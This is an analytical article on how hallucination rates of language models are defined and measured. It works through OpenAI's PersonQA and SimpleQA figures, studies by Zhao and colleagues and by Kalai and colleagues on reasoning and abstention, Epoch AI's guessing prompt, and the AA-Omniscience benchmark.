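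| o1 | April 2025 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | December 2024 | 28 | 52 | 20 | 65 |
| o1-mini | December 2024 | 20 | 27 | 53 | 57 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| o4-mini | August 2025 | 36 | 36 | 28 | 50 |

OpenAI found a rise from one reasoning model to another, but these figures do not show that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. o1 and o1-mini had lower rates than their counterparts without reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. o3's published rate was slightly higher than GPT-4o's, but o3 attempted more questions, and the answers it gave were about as reliable. Techzine reports a rate of 19 per cent for GPT-4.5, another model without reasoning, which is between the rates for o1 and o3.

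The two small reasoning models clearly show how abstention drives the published rate. The hallucination rate rose from 27 per cent for o1-mini to 48 per cent for o4-mini, nearly as steeply as from o1 to o3. But both models had an error rate of 57 per cent over the questions they attempted. The published rate rose because o4-mini attempted far more questions. Its accuracy was also higher, at 36 per cent compared with 20 per cent for o1-mini.

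o1's own figures changed between the two cards. OpenAI says in the April card that its comparison values come from the latest versions of older models and "may vary slightly" from those at launch, but o1's accuracy fell by 8 points and its share of unanswered questions rose by 12. Measured against the December figures, o3's hallucination rate is 1.65 times o1's, not twice. This comparison is not kinder to o3 overall, since its lead in accuracy shrinks from 12 points to 4 and the penalty at which o1 overtakes it drops from 0.7 to 0.3.

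The change in o4-mini's figures is harder to explain. Its reported hallucination rate fell from 48 per cent in April 2025 to 36 per cent in August, while its accuracy stayed the same. The names of the model and the test did not change, yet the rate fell by 12 points, compared with a gap of 17 points between o1 and o3. OpenAI could have updated the model, the prompt or the grader, but the gpt-oss card does not explain the difference.

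### Does longer reasoning make a model answer more?

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 separately, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning itself makes a model more willing to answer. A better test is to vary how long one model reasons. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) did this with 14 reasoning models. The closed-book questions included 800 from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what ordinary users want to know. The rest were all 824 questions in FRAMES, which require a model to combine facts. For example, one FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

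For most commercial models, Zhao and colleagues changed a setting that controls the amount of reasoning. For several open models, they appended "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped. They told all but two of the models to answer only when sure. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and its grades differed from those of human annotators on 2 of 300 sampled responses.

Longer reasoning made little difference to most models' accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. The error rate over all questions changed much more. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

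Most of these changes came from the attempt rate. Zhao and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b had abstained at low effort on 95.0 per cent of the SimpleQA questions that it got wrong at high effort but not at low effort. Grok-3 mini changed in the opposite direction, with 93.1 per cent of the errors that disappeared at high effort becoming abstentions and the rest becoming right answers.

These two percentages partly reflect how few questions the models can answer. In OpenAI's own test, gpt-oss-20b got about 7 per cent of SimpleQA right, so its share of right answers could not fall much. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these percentages, because each response is right, wrong or an abstention. If the share of right answers stays flat while the share of wrong ones rises by 25 points, abstentions must fall by 25 points.

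Zhao and colleagues also read the chains of thought for clues to why this happens. On one question, about when the AI association AAAI had recognised a researcher, gpt-oss-20b went through a few possibilities at low reasoning effort and then abstained. At high effort it started with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended with "fairly sure", but the year was wrong. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias in people.

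As further evidence, they report that wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared 45.7 per cent of the way through the chain of thought at low effort and 17.2 per cent of the way through at high effort. This is weaker support than it seems, because the percentage also depends on the length of the chain. An answer that appears after 100 words is halfway through a chain of 200 words but a tenth of the way through a chain of 1,000, even if the model behaved identically up to that point.

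With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out before it finished reasoning, and then abstained. With a larger budget it could finish, so it attempted more questions, but the additional answers were often wrong.

### Switching reasoning on

Zhao and colleagues also compared models with reasoning switched on and off (or, for GPT-5, set to low and minimal), and here accuracy did change. The table gives their SimpleQA results for four models, in per cent, with the last two columns recomputed.

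| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy | Error rate over all questions | Attempt rate | Error rate over attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1 | 24.5 | 44.6 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5 | Low | 41.4 | 14.9 | 56.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 41.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4 | 48.1 | 70.5 | 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0 | 37.5 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 25.9 | 46.3 | 72.2 | 64.1 |
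| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 90.1 |

With some reasoning, GPT-5 improved on every measure. It got twice as many questions right, and its attempted answers were wrong half as often. The change in Gemini 2.5 Flash resembles the step from o1-mini to o4-mini, because its error rate over all questions rose by 19 points while its attempted answers were about as reliable as before. Qwen3-8B's error rate over all questions fell by 47 points, almost entirely because it stopped answering.

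The hallucination rate over all questions can be misleading, as GPT-5's results on FRAMES show. When the model was allowed to reason, its accuracy rose from 14.6 to 64.9 per cent and its error rate over attempted answers fell from 42 to 19 per cent. Yet its hallucination rate over all questions rose by about half, from 10.4 to 15.4 per cent.

### Why more reasoning cannot supply missing facts

Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model and R the answer it finally gives. Without search or other tools, everything in the chain of thought comes from the question and the model, so R cannot contain more information about A than M does:

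I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum probability of failing to give it:

P(R ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

Take the birthday of a person who never appeared in the training data. The model has no information about it, so I(A; M | c) is zero, and m is 365. The formula then gives a failure rate of at least 88 per cent, however long the model reasons. (The bound is loose, since a guess would actually fail 364 times in 365.)

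This formula counts an abstention as a failure. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the theory therefore sets a limit on accuracy but does not predict the hallucination rate. A model that knows nothing about the birthday could have a hallucination rate of zero if it always abstained, or nearly 100 per cent if it always guessed.

Despite this limit, reasoning can help a model recall facts it would otherwise fail to produce, and GPT-5's doubled accuracy suggests that such facts are common. Reasoning also helps when the model can look things up. On 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find information, GPT-5-mini's accuracy with a search tool rose from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent as it reasoned for longer, and its error rate over all questions fell from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without search, longer reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its error rate by more than 10 percentage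 points.

More computation can also make models answer less often. When Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 15 responses to each question and took the most common one, the error rate over all questions fell for all five models they tried, mostly because the models abstained more often.

These experiments make OpenAI's account of o3 plausible, since they show that the attempt rate can change a great deal while the model's knowledge stays the same. They do not confirm it, because o3 and o1 differ in training as well as in how long they reason. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause of the changes in attempt rate to future work.

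### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not released PersonQA's questions, said how many there are or described the grader. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the test, check the reference answers or see how the grader treats partly correct answers. They also can't see why o1 left 37 per cent of the questions unanswered. It may have said it didn't know some of the answers and refused other questions for privacy reasons. The privacy refusals would be little evidence of whether o1 recognises the limits of its knowledge.

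The doubling reported in the headlines, from 16 to 33 per cent, is probably not due to chance, which would rarely produce so large a gap even if PersonQA had only 100 questions. The error rate over attempted answers also rose, from 25 to 36 per cent, but OpenAI has not disclosed the number of questions, so it is unclear whether this rise could be chance. With 100 questions, it would be only about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 4.5 times its standard error, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. These estimates treat the two models' results as independent.

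## GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and the effect of instructions on abstention

o4-mini answers nearly every SimpleQA question and gets most of them wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI compared it with a newer small reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, which abstained on about half of the same questions. Kalai and colleagues used the pair in the company's post on why models hallucinate (where the newer model appears as gpt-5-thinking-mini). The first three rows below are OpenAI's, and the other three follow from them.

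| SimpleQA, per cent | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22 | 24 |
| Error rate over all questions | 26 | 75 |
| Unanswered | 52 | 1 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 54 | 76 |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 33 | 99 |
| Net score (L = 1) | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, with 2 more right answers per 100 questions, but it also gave 49 more wrong ones. If wrong answers are penalised, o4-mini scores higher only when the penalty is less than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right answer.

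These figures don't show which model can answer more questions correctly. GPT-5-mini may have been able to answer some of the questions it abstained on, and the only way to find out is to get it to answer them.

### The same pair with a scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues did this for their 2026 paper in *Nature*. They asked both models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. In one condition the prompt contained only the question. In the other it also included a scoring rule with no penalty for wrong answers, so that a model unsure of the answer should guess. The error rates over attempted answers are recomputed.

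| SimpleQA, per cent | GPT-5-mini, no rule | GPT-5-mini, errors free | o4-mini, no rule | o4-mini, errors free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Error rate over all questions | 20.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| Unanswered | 63.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 57 | 78 | 79 | 80 |

The added rule multiplied GPT-5-mini's error rate over all questions by 3.7. It hardly affected o4-mini, which was already guessing at almost everything.

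GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini in accuracy, by 1.6 points, or about 70 questions. Its 4.6-point deficit without the rule therefore came from abstaining, not from knowing less. Both differences are too large to be due to chance.

With the rule, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per 100, and got 6 more right and 56 more wrong. If its answers to the other questions stayed the same, only about 9 per cent of the new guesses were right, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it gave without the rule. So GPT-5-mini could identify, at least roughly, the questions it couldn't answer. Abstaining on them was worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right one does good.

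The rerun doesn't match OpenAI's 2025 figures, even where the models saw only the question. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 16 per cent instead of 22, and o4-mini's was about 21 instead of 24, though in OpenAI's April 2025 system card it was 20. With more than 4,000 questions, a 6-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kalai and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their rerun used OpenRouter's default settings, and OpenAI could have tested a different version of the model, let it reason for longer or used another grader.

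GPT-5-mini changed mainly in how often it abstained, which rose from 52 to 63 per cent. Its error rate on attempted answers rose much less, from 54 to 57 per cent, and o4-mini's rose from 76 to 79. Still, mixing the two sources could put either model ahead on accuracy. GPT-5-mini leads by 22 to 21 per cent if its accuracy comes from OpenAI's 2025 figures and o4-mini's comes from the rerun, but trails by 16 to 24 if the sources are swapped.

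### Why accuracy never rewards an abstention

Accuracy has no penalty for errors, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a guess is always available, whatever the model believes, as long as the grader gives no credit for abstaining. A model that doesn't know an answer can still list the plausible candidates, and at least one of them must have some chance of being right.

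Under this rule, even random guessing scores better on average than abstaining. A model that picks a random date for each of 3,650 birthdays it has never seen can expect about 10 right answers and 3,640 false ones. The right answers raise its accuracy, and the false ones count the same as abstentions.

Better models would not remove the problem entirely. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 preprint that a model with a search engine faces the same incentive to guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. Some answers cannot be found at all, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public.

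They also give a theoretical reason to expect a model to get some facts wrong. Models first learn by predicting text, before developers train them to behave as assistants. Under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate after this first stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could turn such errors into abstentions, but a developer who compares versions of a model by accuracy would see the change as a loss or, at best, no gain.

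This last step is the least certain in the argument. The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its accuracy, but it can't show that developers have rejected more cautious models to rank higher on a leaderboard, and neither paper documents a case. GPT-5-mini is a small counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

Accuracy scoring is common. In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards that combine existing tests: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest part of MATH, and MuSR. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

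The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could still score higher than an abstention.

The survey is small, and several of the ten tests have little to do with recalling facts, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software. Some newer tests do credit abstention. Each question in *KGHaluBench* requires three facts, and an abstention earns one point out of three. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score on its leaderboard.

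### Open rubrics and the threshold for answering

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have done this, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and the instructions to candidates included the penalty. Tests of language models have usually applied such penalties only when scoring the responses, without including them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues call this a closed rubric, in contrast to the open rubrics they propose.

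Most of their experiments give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, which they find simpler to understand. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, where t is between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and t if it abstains, so it should answer when p is greater than t.

This is the same incentive as the penalised score. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t leaves the order of all scores unchanged, and makes an abstention worth 0 and a wrong answer −t / (1 − t). The penalty is therefore

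L = t / (1 − t)

and solving for t gives the threshold from the first section:

t = L / (1 + L)

The experiments used four penalties:

| Penalty L | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds t | Error rate over attempted answers at which the score is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

(The 2025 preprint pairs the 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

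A model should abstain more as the stated threshold rises, and the answers it still gives should become more reliable. The preprint calls this "behavioral calibration". A tester can check it by counting right and wrong answers at each threshold, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

### Comparing curves instead of single points

An ordinary test gives one attempt rate and one error rate for each model. If testers repeat it at several thresholds, they can plot a curve of the error rate among attempted answers against the attempt rate. Work on selective prediction, which Terven and colleagues review, studies this trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

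In the rerun, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 57 per cent when it attempted 37 per cent of the questions, and 78 per cent when it attempted nearly all of them. If it had abstained at random, the error rate would have been about 78 per cent in both cases. If it had abstained only on questions it would get wrong, all 21.8 of its right answers per 100 questions would have been among the 36.8 it attempted, for an error rate of 41 per cent. Its actual 57 per cent is a little over halfway from the random result to the ideal one.

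o4-mini's two points are both at attempt rates above 97 per cent. There its error rate is within 2 points of GPT-5-mini's. Nobody knows from this experiment what o4-mini's error rate would be if it attempted only 37 per cent of the questions, because the experiment never told it to answer only when sure. It might do as well as GPT-5-mini. The comparison of 57 with 79 per cent therefore shows that the two models behave differently by default, but not that GPT-5-mini is better at recognising what it doesn't know.

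Curves can distinguish these possibilities. If one model's curve lies below another's at every attempt rate, it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones for any number of attempts. It will score higher under any penalty, provided it can be made to answer as often as is best under that penalty. If the curves cross, one model is better for users who want an answer to most questions and the other for users who want only reliable answers.

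Curves take more work to produce because each point needs another run of the test. They depend on both what a model knows and how well it follows the instruction. Someone who gives no instruction gets the model's default behavior, which is only one point on the curve, and finding that point still requires a test without a stated rule.

### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score would lead a developer to adopt or reject a method that reduces hallucinations. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the full SimpleQA set in February 2026. (The instructions that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which version produced the results.)

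The method is a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then compares its two answers. If they agree, it returns the first one; otherwise it returns "I don't know". The idea is that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned but vary the ones it makes up, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

The table gives the average score per question at penalties of 0 and 1. A score at L = 0 is simply accuracy.

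| Model and penalty | No rule, one answer | No rule, with check | Rule stated, one answer | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, L = 0 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, L = 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5, L = 0 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, L = 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4, L = 0 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4, L = 1 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
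| Claude Opus 4.5, L = 0 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, L = 1 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the models saw no rule, the check lowered the accuracy of all four and raised all four net scores. Subtracting the score at L = 1 from the score at L = 0 gives the share of wrong answers to within about a point. That share fell from 28 to 9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44 to 14 for GPT-5, from 47 to 15 for Grok 4 and from 30 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though GPT-5, for example, gave 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 7 fewer right ones.

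When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every score, including accuracy. This is the paper's main experimental case for open rubrics, but the accuracy result is weaker than it looks. At L = 0 the model is instructed never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. That could well improve accuracy without a stated rule too. The experiment does show that a model given the rule can use its second answer in whichever way the rule rewards.

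Stating the rule also helped without any check. At L = 1, this raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did on its own. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two were equally effective. Stating the rule adds about one sentence to the prompt, while the check requires a second answer and a comparison for every question.

The rule also changed the comparison between models. With no rule, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 in accuracy. When both were told that errors carried no penalty, the gap was 4 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, and once told this it got some of those right, whether by knowledge or by guessing. Kalai and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the four models, because they ran each at its default settings and did not account for cost.

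At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they gave a single answer, even though the prompt stated the rule. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored zero. By the thresholds in the table above, more than 25 per cent of their attempted answers were wrong at L = 3 and more than 10 per cent at L = 9.

A model can always abstain on a hard question, so SimpleQA's difficulty doesn't excuse these results. Errors in the test also explain little of them. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 per cent of the questions were faulty, and a model marked wrong on all of those and right on the rest would still score 0.70 at L = 9.

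Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more often when the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. The models still did not abstain often enough, which agrees with the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues had found in older models by asking for confidence scores.

### Epoch AI tells models to guess

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, has adopted the zero-penalty rule for a different purpose. Since 27 August 2026 it has added an instruction to every question when it runs SimpleQA Verified, the revised set of 1,000 questions. The instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". Epoch AI then tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is far more useful than "I don't know", and asks for a single best guess.

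Epoch made the change because models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Given the bare question, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent, so Haiku could not have scored above 18 per cent, however much it knew. Epoch tried nine candidate instructions and the bare question on 12 models, then chose the wording that Generality Labs recommended. Across the models it retested, the average share of unanswered questions fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent.

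The instruction suits Epoch's aim of measuring what models know. Epoch reports only accuracy, which it finds easier to interpret than the F-score Google uses, and feeds the results into an index of general capability. It has withdrawn the scores it measured without the instruction because they are not comparable with the new ones.

But the new results provide almost no information about how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. With so few abstentions, the share of wrong answers is close to 100 per cent minus accuracy, and it includes guesses that a model would not have made without the instruction to answer. GPT-5-mini's error rate on the original SimpleQA rose from 21 to 77 per cent under a similar instruction, so a hallucination rate taken from such a test could be several times the usual rate.

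### Objections to stated penalties

People seldom tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics resemble real use more closely. In their results, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are wrong about equally often when told that errors carry no penalty, but o4-mini gives nearly four times as many false answers as GPT-5-mini when told nothing about penalties. A leaderboard that used only the zero-penalty rule would hide this difference, which most users would notice. Testing with higher penalties might not reveal it either, because a developer could train a model to be careful only when the prompt mentions a penalty.

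Kalai and colleagues reply that people also guess more in exams than in everyday life, and that an open rubric lets a model make the same distinction. They add that a closed rubric with a suitable penalty for each question could test whether a model judges the stakes for itself, although those penalties would be hard to choose. This seems a reason to report both open-rubric and closed-rubric results, since they measure different things.

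The company that deploys a model could also state the stakes on its users' behalf. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach without changing the model. It asks the model how confident it is and adds a set of payoffs to the prompt, along with some norms about truthfulness and humility.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". (It can stand for Production Guild of Great Britain.) They note that a made-up acronym is usually harmless, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. A single penalty for wrong answers treats both errors alike. OpenAI's specification for how its models should behave avoids this problem because it only ranks the outcomes, placing a right answer above no answer and no answer above a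 wrong one.

They answer that no test could set the ideal penalty for every question and every user, but that a stated penalty is fair even if it is arbitrary, because every model can adapt to it. One model could then, in principle, be the best at all penalties. If the penalty is hidden, whether a model that often abstains beats one that often guesses depends on how high the penalty happens to be. Even with a stated penalty, users must work out which penalty matches their own needs, and a leaderboard that averages over several penalties makes that choice for them.

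How a test treats hedged answers, such as "I would guess 1912", also matters more when penalties are high. If 1912 is wrong and L = 9, the response gets 0 points if the grader counts it as an abstention and −9 if the grader counts it as an answer. Kalai and colleagues say that tests should eventually handle degrees of doubt. For now they prefer to test the basic decision of whether to answer, partly because exact confidence levels lead to odd sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

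Asking for confidence separately, as Humanity's Last Exam does, would avoid such sentences. But the resulting calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, not how often it hallucinates. A model that answered every question falsely and stated zero confidence would have a perfect calibration error of zero, while one that was always right but stated zero confidence would have the worst possible score.

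## AA-Omniscience and the 91 per cent headline

In December 2025, technology news sites reported that Gemini 3 Flash, a new Google model, had a hallucination rate of 91 per cent. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* includes a social media post whose author asks whether anyone can use such a model for anything serious. The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

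The 91 per cent is the share of Gemini 3 Flash's non-correct responses that were wrong answers. The other 9 per cent were abstentions or partly correct answers. The model's accuracy was 54 per cent on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintained in March 2026, so 46 of every 100 responses were non-correct, and about 42 of those were wrong answers. That makes its error rate about 42 per cent over all questions and 44 per cent over attempted answers, which are both high but less than half the headline figure.

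Reporters mostly understood this. TechRadar warned readers that the figure did not mean that 91 per cent of the model's answers were false, and Vice pointed out that the testers had also found Gemini 3 Flash to have the highest accuracy of any model so far. Both explained the figure as how often the model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. That is close, but the test can't measure what a model knows. A lucky guess counts as correct and is left out of the denominator, while a misremembered fact that the model had good reason to trust counts the same as a bluff. TechRadar also described these as cases with no answer in the training data or no definitive public source, but every question in the test has a reference answer from a published source.

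A similar headline had appeared a month earlier about another Google model. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of 40 models, at 53 per cent, and the highest net score, at 13, but also a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. The article defined that rate as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts". Read literally, this definition would give every model a rate of 100 per cent, because an incorrect attempt is a false response. The rate is informative because its denominator also includes abstentions.

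### How the test works

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that matter at work rather than trivia, and chose these fields partly because they account for 44 per cent of US wages.

A program built on GPT-5 wrote the AA-Omniscience questions, whereas people wrote those for SimpleQA. The program turned facts from sources such as official documentation into questions, then revised or discarded the weak ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the program changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of the documentation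 rather than of Python.

Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set hard, which raises error rates, as it does on SimpleQA. Testing on several companies' models makes the set less likely to be unusually hard for one company's models. The researchers acknowledge that the wording may suit OpenAI's models because GPT-5 wrote and filtered all the questions.

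The prompt instructs the models to give just the answer, and adds that admitting they don't know is better than getting it wrong. This falls between the open and closed rubrics that Kalai and colleagues distinguish, because it ranks an abstention above an error without specifying by how much. One model might therefore answer whenever it is more than half sure, and another only when it is nearly certain, so the hallucination rate partly measures how a model interprets this instruction. The rate also applies only to use with such an instruction, which most users don't give.

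Another language model grades the responses, and some of its rules favour cautious wording. In one grading example, a response says that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, so a model can admit ignorance and still suggest answers without risking a penalty. The line between correct and partly correct is less clear. Under the grading prompt, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference answer is 28.

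Jackson and colleagues ran each model through the questions once. They justify this by reporting that when they ran a sample of models ten times, the net scores had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100.

### Three measures and the model that never answers

Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025 with three measures: accuracy, the hallucination rate, and the net score, which they originally called the Omniscience Index. Only three of the first 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

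A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth. Jackson and colleagues point this out, but add that no real model came close, since the lowest attempt rate was 42 per cent and the next lowest 65 per cent. They suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, compared with zero for the program that never answers.

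That change would not affect the hallucination rate, and the same program would still score 0 per cent on it. A very low rate is therefore worth checking against accuracy. In March 2026 the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues listed the reasoning versions of Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus at 0 per cent, although Claude 4.1 Opus had scored 48 per cent at launch. Neither model appeared in the leaderboard's list of accuracy scores, so the zeros probably represented missing results.

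Accuracy and the hallucination rate are enough to recover the other measures. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Error rate over all questions | h(1 − a) |
| Error rate over attempted answers | h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a)) |
| Net score | a − h(1 − a) |

The formula for attempted answers slightly overstates the error rate because it leaves out partly correct answers. The other two formulas are exact, apart from rounding.

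### Equally reliable answers, very different rates

Jackson and colleagues announced at launch that Anthropic's Claude models had taken the top places on the hallucination leaderboard. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest rate, at 26 per cent (the announcement gives 28 in one place). GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 81 per cent. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the rest are derived from them.

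| AA-Omniscience, per cent | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39 | 16 |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 81 | 26 |
| Error rate over all questions | 49 | 22 |
| Attempt rate | 88 | 38 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 56 | 58 |
| Net score (L = 1) | −10 | −6 |

GPT-5's published rate is three times Haiku's, but the answers the two models gave were about equally likely to be wrong. Haiku's rate is lower because it gave fewer than half as many answers. Accounting for partly correct answers changes this comparison little. The lowest attempt rate in the paper, 42 per cent, is almost certainly Haiku's, which means that about 4 per cent of its responses were partly correct. Counting these as attempts lowers the share of its attempted answers that were wrong to about 52 per cent. GPT-5's share would also fall, by an amount that depends on how many of its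 answers were partly correct.

Jackson and colleagues class Haiku as less knowledgeable but more reliable. That is fair if "reliable" means declining to answer when it doesn't have the right answer. But when Haiku does answer, a user has no more reason to trust that answer than one from GPT-5.

The published rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus, 88 and 48 per cent, are another example. Subtracting each model's net score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 31 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus. As shares of attempted answers, these are 43 and 46 per cent, so Gemini 3 Pro was, if anything, slightly more reliable when it answered, despite its much higher published rate.

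### What this denominator is good for

The error rate over non-correct responses measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, separately from how many questions it gets right. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and abstains on 10, and another gets 20 right, 40 wrong and abstains on 40. The second gives four times as many false answers, mostly because it can answer fewer questions correctly. Both have a rate of 50 per cent, because each gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it doesn't get right.

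Two versions of Google's Pro model show how useful this can be. On the March 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56 per cent and a net score of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55 per cent and a net score of 33. The net score rose because the share of wrong answers fell from about 40 to 22 per cent of all questions, an improvement that accuracy alone would not show. The hallucination rate therefore fell from about 90 to 50 per cent. Google had evidently made the model less likely to guess without noticeably changing its accuracy.

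This rate also doesn't depend on how many very easy questions a test contains. If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, removing 20 questions that every model gets right raises its error rate over all questions from 20 to 25 per cent and its error rate over attempted answers from 25 to 33 per cent. Its error rate over non-correct responses stays at 50 per cent, because the denominator excludes correct answers. The filter that OpenAI used for SimpleQA would have inflated this rate less than the other two.

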